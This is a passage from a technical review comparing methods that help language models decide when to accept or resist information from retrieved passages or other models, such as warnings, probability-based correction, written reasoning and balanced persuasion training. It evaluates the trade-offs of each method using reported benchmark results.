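Reasoning-first was the only method that raised both rates on MMLU. Resistance rose by 2.6 points and receptivity by 2.2, but neither gain is statistically significant. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it raised resistance and lowered receptivity, like the other methods. Hussain and Nielbo then divided the MMLU subjects into 20 where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that mostly require recall.

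| MMLU subjects | Change in resistance (95% interval) | Change in receptivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Derivable | +7.2 (2.0 to 12.4) | +9.6 (0.4 to 19.2) |
| Recall | +0.9 (−4.1 to 6.4) | −1.3 (−7.4 to 5.0) |

They drew this division after seeing the overall pattern, which makes it easier to find a difference by chance. To check the division, they gave the written criterion to a rater who knew nothing about the study, and the rater agreed on 56 of the 57 subjects. The difference also appeared in each half of the subjects. These checks make it unlikely that they chose the categories to produce the difference, but both checks use the same questions and models, so only new data can confirm the result.

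Even if the gain is real, the models may not have become better at judging their peers. In the run that sorted the questions, they had to answer immediately, so they could probably have solved some of the "unknown" questions with more time. Given that time, a model could reach the right answer while ignoring its peers, and Hussain and Nielbo would still count it as receptive. They did not run the reasoning prompt without peers, which would have shown how often this happened. Users benefit either way, but higher closed-book accuracy would explain the gain just as well as better judgment of other models' claims.

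The study did not test whether these results hold for passages. Unlike a peer who only names an answer, a passage gives the model dates, names and other details to check, which may contradict each other or the question. Prompts might therefore work better with passages, as the warning prompt in FutureBench perhaps did.

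## Judging whether a method improves both abilities

Suppose a developer adds an instruction to GPT-4o's prompt in ClashEval, and the false adoption rate falls from 61% to 30% while the correction rate falls from 90% to 80%. Simply making the model trust passages less would probably have lowered the correction rate further, because the curve predicted from its original d′ gives a correction rate of only about 69% when the false adoption rate is 30%. The instruction has therefore improved the model's judgment. If the correction rate had fallen to 60% with the same drop in false adoption, its judgment would have become worse.

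A method counts as an improvement if it meets either of these conditions:

- Neither rate gets worse, and at least one gets better.
- The method's point lies above the trade-off curve of the same model without the method.

The first condition is easier to check because it doesn't require a curve. A method can meet the second if it loses a few corrections but avoids far more false answers than a change in willingness alone would. Most of the peer-pressure prompts in the previous section meet neither condition because their results lie close to one line. The instruction to change an answer only for a good argument roughly halved GPT-6 Luna's correction rate without a reliable gain in d′, and the fine-tuning in the 27-model comparison mostly changed willingness.

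Papers on new methods rarely include a trade-off curve, but many report enough for a simpler check. A developer can always delete the passage from a random share p of the prompts. If a is closed-book accuracy, this gives

accuracy with true passages = Acc_t − p(Acc_t − a)

accuracy with false passages = Acc_f + p(a − Acc_f)

As p goes from 0 to 1, the system moves along a straight line from the original model to one that ignores every passage. A method that doesn't beat this line is no better than deleting passages at random. Beating the line is only a minimum requirement, since a good confidence threshold may beat it too.

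The rates before and after applying the method also have to cover the same questions. If the method involves training, the tester should keep the original sorting and report the new closed-book accuracy separately.

### Keeping the more probable answer

Token probability correction, which Wu and colleagues tested on ClashEval, runs the model with and without the passage. It averages the probabilities of the tokens in each answer and keeps the answer with the higher average. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. False adoption fell from 61% to 39% of known items, but GPT-4o kept its wrong answer on 9% of unknown items, up from 4%.

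Raw probabilities are hard to compare because answers given with a passage have a very different distribution from closed-book answers. The calibrated version, described earlier, compares ranks instead. It beat random replacement, but it still needs checking against the curve.

The paper reports how often the calibrated method kept a wrong answer, but not H. Accuracy is (H + R)/2, which limits H to a range. The last column gives the correction rate the original model would have at the new false adoption rate, assuming a constant d′.

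| Model | F, before | F, after | H, before | H, after | H on the original curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 21% | 90% | 72–83% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 22% | 84% | 62–71% | 46% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 22% | 79% | 52–62% | 49% |

The method fails the first condition for all three models because H falls. It seems to meet the second, clearly for the two GPT models and narrowly for Llama-3. But the result for GPT-4o depends on the shape of the curve. If z(H) plotted against z(F) had a slope of 0.6 instead of 1, the predicted H would be about 75%, which is inside the measured range. Sweeping the threshold would settle the question. Wu and colleagues could have done this with their saved answers by keeping the closed-book answer only when its rank was higher by some margin, then varying the margin.

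### Confidence rules, warnings and written reasoning

Huang and colleagues compared two groups of methods. In the rule-based group, which includes token probability correction, the model gives one answer from memory and one from the passage, and a fixed rule picks between them. The rule may use a confidence score for one or both answers. It may also use the model's judgment of whether its answer from memory is right, or whether the passage is right.

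In the self-guided group, the model makes the choice. The simpler version includes a warning that the passage may be wrong, puts the question first and has the model give only its final answer. The longer version has the model write out the facts behind its own answer, check the passage against them and then decide.

The table averages their results over six datasets, weighted equally. The break-even is the share of false passages above which a method beats the plain prompt.

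| Method | GPT-4o mini, true / false | Break-even | Llama-3-8B, true / false | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 93.3% / 10.1% | – | 91.8% / 10.2% | – |
| No passage | 59.0% / 59.0% | 41% | 47.4% / 47.4% | 54% |
| Token probability correction | 90.0% / 26.7% | 17% | 85.1% / 21.8% | 37% |
| Threshold on the model's confidence in its own answer | 81.4% / 52.5% | 22% | 74.1% / 43.3% | 35% |
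| Warning, answer only | 91.6% / 46.2% | 5% | 86.4% / 25.0% | 27% |
| Written reasoning | 87.1% / 51.9% | 13% | 79.5% / 27.5% | 42% |
| Written reasoning, after training | – | – | 82.5% / 42.3% | 23% |

With GPT-4o mini, the warning is the most attractive method. It lowered accuracy by 1.7 points with true passages and raised it by 36 points with false ones. Deleting passages at random until accuracy with true passages fell by the same 1.7 points would have raised accuracy with false ones by only about 2.4 points. On TriviaQA and ClashEval, the warning raised accuracy with both kinds of passage, so it meets even the first condition there.

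Part of the gain probably comes from the change of instructions alone, since the plain prompt told the model to use the passage.

The average over all questions also understates the loss, as it does for FutureBench's warning prompt. If the loss falls entirely on unknown items, dividing it by 1 − a gives the drop in H. For GPT-4o mini, the drop is about 4 points for the warning, 15 for written reasoning and 29 for the confidence threshold. The threshold therefore loses a large share of valid corrections in exchange for a 6-point gain over the warning with false passages.

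The main result for GPT-4o is an average gain of 24.2 points in situated faithfulness over the plain prompt. That score is the mean of accuracy with true passages and accuracy with false passages, so their sum rose by 48.4 points. GPT-4o already scored 92.6% with true passages under the plain prompt and could gain at most 7.4 points there, so accuracy with false passages must have risen by at least 41 points. If accuracy with false passages stayed at or below closed-book accuracy, accuracy with true passages fell by no more than about 7 points.

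In practice, a model can score slightly above that ceiling. GPT-4o mini answered 20.0% of ClashEval's questions correctly without a passage but 25.3% with a false passage and the warning. The passage may have helped it recall facts it had missed, or it may have gotten some closed-book questions wrong by chance.

Models were better at judging their own memory than at judging the passage. With false passages, GPT-4o mini got 52.5% right when the choice depended on its confidence in its own answer, and 18.5% when it depended on its confidence in the passage's answer. But a threshold on the model's confidence in its own answer doesn't use the passage, so it has the weakness of relying on self-doubt described earlier.

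Better calibration doesn't necessarily help either. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### What the 8.9-point gain compares

Llama-3-8B was worse than GPT-4o mini at reasoning about conflicts. One question asked which city had Richard Daley as mayor for 21 years, and the false passage named Philadelphia. The model correctly wrote that Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976. It then wrote that it had no information about him being mayor anywhere else, but chose Philadelphia.

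Huang and colleagues used pairs of the model's own arguments to train it to reason better. When its closed-book answer was wrong, they gave it a true passage and asked it to explain why the passage was right. Then they told it, falsely, that its own answer was right and asked it to explain why. They trained it to prefer the first argument to the second. For questions it had answered correctly, they used a false passage and trained it to prefer the argument for its own answer.

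Training raised situated faithfulness by 8.9 points over the untrained model with the same reasoning prompt. Accuracy rose by 3 points with true passages and 15 with false ones, so the method meets the first condition on that comparison. The plain prompt is a stronger baseline for true passages. Compared with it, the trained model gained 32 points with false passages but lost 9 with true ones, which would lower H from about 84% to 67% if the loss fell on unknown items. Developers who expect fewer than about 23% of their passages to be false would do better with the plain prompt.

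The trained model still does far better than random deletion, which would reach only 18% with false passages for the same loss of accuracy with true ones. The untrained model comes closer when it uses calibrated confidence scores and a threshold chosen for each dataset, scoring 83.5% with true passages and 38.2% with false ones. The trained model is about 3 points above a line through the tuned threshold settings, so tuning the threshold gives most of its advantage over the plain prompt without any training.

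The gain also shrank on FreshQA and ClashEval, which were not used in training. On average, the trained model beat the untrained reasoning prompt by 5.9 points but the plain prompt by only about 1.6. On FreshQA, accuracy with true passages fell from 91.3% with the plain prompt to 70.0% with the trained model.

Llama learned less from GPT-4o's arguments than from its own. GPT-4o can argue from facts that Llama doesn't have, and a model trained on such arguments may learn to cite facts it can't recall. This suggests that this kind of training should start from the model's own closed-book answers.

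### Training in both directions

The clearest comparison of one-sided and balanced training uses claims made by other models rather than passages. It is useful here because the same three models received each kind of training and were then tested on both resisting and accepting persuasion. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B argue about trivia questions for up to four turns.

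At each turn, the models wrote several alternative replies, and each reply led to its own continuation. A reply's score was the number of right answers in it and in all the replies that followed from it. The researchers then paired replies to the same message and trained models to prefer the one with the higher score. In some pairs, the better reply kept a right answer, and in others it gave up a wrong one. For balanced training, they used equal numbers of both kinds of pair.

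In half of the test conversations, the model had given a right answer and the other model argued for a wrong one. The other half was the reverse. The table shows how often each model kept its own right answer, then how often it accepted the other model's right answer.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% / 66% | 27% / 59% | 55% / 62% |
| Only to accept | 21% / 63% | 28% / 57% | 42% / 66% |
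| Only to resist | 65% / 22% | 55% / 19% | 51% / 14% |
| Both | 53% / 59% | 62% / 60% | 80% / 69% |

Training only to resist made all three models reject most good arguments, and it didn't even raise the 70B model's resistance on this test. Balanced training did best overall for every model. It met the first condition for both Llama models, although the 8B model's one-point gain in acceptance is too small to mean much.

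Mistral gained 28 points of resistance but lost 6 points of acceptance, so it fails the first condition. The loss may not be real, because it is about as large as the variation between training runs. If Mistral had lost those 6 points by ignoring the other model at random, its resistance would have reached only about 33%, not 53%.

Common tests that measure only resistance would have wrongly favored the model trained only to resist. On a set of persuasive arguments for false claims, the 70B model adopted the claim 61% of the time before training, 15% after training only to resist, and 23% after balanced training. In another test, a user replied "Are you sure?" to each answer. The untrained model's accuracy fell by 33 points, and the resist-only model's by 0.4. But the resist-only model started from 44% accuracy instead of 73%, because in some runs it had learned to refuse questions, which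 left it with fewer correct answers to lose.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also looked at when the balanced 8B model changes its answer. The probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choice about 96% of the time. How confident the other model sounded made no significant difference. The balanced model had in effect learned to make the comparison that token probability correction makes from outside the model. This is a sensible way to choose between two answers, but it gives little weight to the argument itself.

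The test may overstate how often the 70B model accepts corrections. The researchers built the test the same way as the training conversations, which the two smaller models produced. A wrong answer in a conversation is therefore a small model's mistake, and the 70B model may already have known the right answer. Some of its accepted corrections could come from recall rather than from following the passage. A closed-book run of each tested model would show which answers it already knew.

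### Writing out the conflict

Written reasoning doesn't always come cheaply, even with a newer model. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt with five steps, which they call context-driven decomposition:

1. Give the answer that the passage supports.
2. Give the answer from memory.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they differ, find the statement that causes the conflict and check it against established facts.
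5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

The evaluation used 2,250 questions, each with an original passage and an altered one. Each alteration swapped a name, changed a date, introduced a contradiction or added distracting evidence. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also wrote the altered passages.

| Prompt | Altered passages | Original passages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.0% | 84.9% |
| Use the passage, but override it if it conflicts with established facts | 73.5% | – |
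| Five steps | 78.1% | 67.2% |

The simple instruction in the second row accounts for 10.5 of the 15.1 points gained with altered passages. The remaining 4.6 came mainly from swapped names and contradictions, where there is one false statement to find. With shifted dates and distracting evidence, the five steps did not beat the standard prompt by more than chance could explain.

With original passages, the five-step prompt scored 17.7 points lower than the standard prompt, so it is better overall only when more than 54% of the passages are altered. The model answered 44.7% of the questions correctly without a passage. If the whole loss fell on the other questions, the correction rate dropped from roughly 73% to 41%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and present the method as a way to study conflicts, not as a better prompt for general use. They compared only the standard and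 five-step prompts on original passages, so their results can't show whether the simple instruction causes a similar loss.

The scores with altered passages call for some caution. A model with no help from the passage would have scored about 45%, but even the standard prompt scored 63.0%, so many altered passages still revealed the right answer. The test therefore partly measures careful reading, and its accuracies can't be converted to resistance rates. Surprisingly, the five-step prompt did better with altered passages than with original ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that leftover evidence and lenient grading raised its score on altered passages, which could explain a high score there but not the lower score on original passages.

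They also tried to save computation by using the five steps only when a separate check found a strong contradiction. The check selected 30% of the questions with altered passages. Accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 63.0% for the standard prompt, but choosing 30% at random would have given about 67.5%. The check therefore added almost nothing on these passages, which a comparison with the standard prompt alone would not show.

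The written steps may not be what improves the answers, either. When the researchers inserted a sentence into Gemini's reasoning stating that there was no conflict and that Gemini would trust the passage, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The same insertion barely changed the accuracy of three Claude models, even though the five-step prompt had raised their accuracy with altered passages by 2 to 5 points. A developer shouldn't assume that a model's written account of a conflict shows how it reached its answer.

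### A one-sentence warning

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested a much shorter intervention, a warning. Three copies of a model debated a question and then voted, and either one or all three had read a passage. The warning told them that extra information "may be unreliable or incorrect" and that they should verify it against their own knowledge and the task.

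The warning appeared to help with false passages without reducing accuracy in other cases. When all three copies had read a false passage, it raised accuracy by 4 to 18 points, and the gain was statistically significant in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. With true passages or none, the change in accuracy ranged from −6 to +3 points and was never statistically significant. Becker and colleagues conclude that developers can use the warning without knowing whether their passages are reliable.

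Known items could be masking a drawback of the warning here too. One of the three datasets, ETHICS, contains questions about whether most people would consider an action ethical. Without a passage, the debates already answered 88% to 90% of the test questions correctly, and true passages didn't raise that, so there were almost no corrections for the warning to prevent.

Complex Web Questions, which requires combining several facts, is a better test because true passages raised accuracy by 14 to 16 points. The table covers debates in which all three copies had read the passage, and it gives 95% intervals for the change with true passages.

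| Model | No passage | True passage | Warning, true passage | Warning, false passage | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 65% | −4 (−10 to +1) | +4 | 50% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 48% | 63% | −6 (−15 to +3) | +11 | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54% | 70% | −3 (−9 to +3) | +16 | 16% |

The changes with true passages are all negative. If they are real, the warning removed between a fifth and two fifths of the benefit of a true passage. None is significant, but with only 98 questions the test couldn't have reliably detected a loss of this size. For GLM-4.7, the interval extends to a loss of the whole benefit. On WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a missing word, the changes with true passages were also slightly negative for all three models.

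When the last speaker's answer counted instead of a vote, the warning did lower GLM-4.7's accuracy on WinoGrande, by 5 points when all three copies had read a true passage and by 7 when none had read anything. With false passages, the warning raised accuracy by 23 points, so across a mix of true and false passages, it would still improve average accuracy if more than about 18% were false.

The gains are probably larger than a developer would see in use. Becker and colleagues ran the debates only on questions whose false passages had passed a check by two other models, and those passages misled a single model far more than the rest did. Still, the warning is easy to add and its downside seems modest, so it is a reasonable default where a sizeable share of passages may be false. Showing that the warning improves judgment would require testing it with true passages on several hundred questions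 that the model can't answer from memory.

### CUB: comparing seven methods

Most of these papers test their own method against a few baselines. The benchmark *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares seven methods on 11 models and three datasets. Two methods adjust the probabilities of the next token, and two switch off parts of the model that carry information from memory or from the passage. The others are fine-tuning, a choice of prompts, and a system in which copies of the model check whether the passage is relevant and whether the answer is faithful to it.

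CUB has three types of passage. Gold passages support the right answer, conflicting ones contradict the model's memory, and irrelevant ones contain nothing that answers the question. No method did well on all three. Methods that made models follow relevant passages more closely tended to do worse with irrelevant ones, and vice versa. Many methods also did much better on CounterFact, a set of short artificial statements, than on the two datasets with more natural text, so testing only on artificial statements would have exaggerated how well they work.

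On CUB, a model scores 1 if it gives the passage's answer, whether the passage is gold or conflicting, so these trade-offs only resemble the one between correction and resistance. For two of the datasets, the researchers created the conflicting passages by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one, such as France instead of Hawaii as Barack Obama's birthplace. A model that answers "Hawaii" scores 0. CUB's robustness score covers only irrelevant passages, where a model scores 1 for repeating its closed-book answer, right or wrong.

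CUB also tunes each method to maximize its average score over the three types of passage, unless the method has its own tuning procedure. A method can score well on two of the three types by following the passage, so tuning can push it toward copying. In DRUID, a set of claims and evidence from the internet, only about 17 of the 4,302 test items (0.4%) have an irrelevant passage, which is too few to measure robustness there.

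CUB is a good test of whether a model follows its documents and ignores noise. It can't show whether a method helps a model reject a false passage, because a method that did so would lose points. The same problem affects its results on model size. Larger models generally scored higher on Natural Questions and DRUID, and on Natural Questions a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters matched an unmodified one with 32 billion. Models earn part of these scores by adopting substituted answers, so a higher score may mean that a model is easier to mislead.
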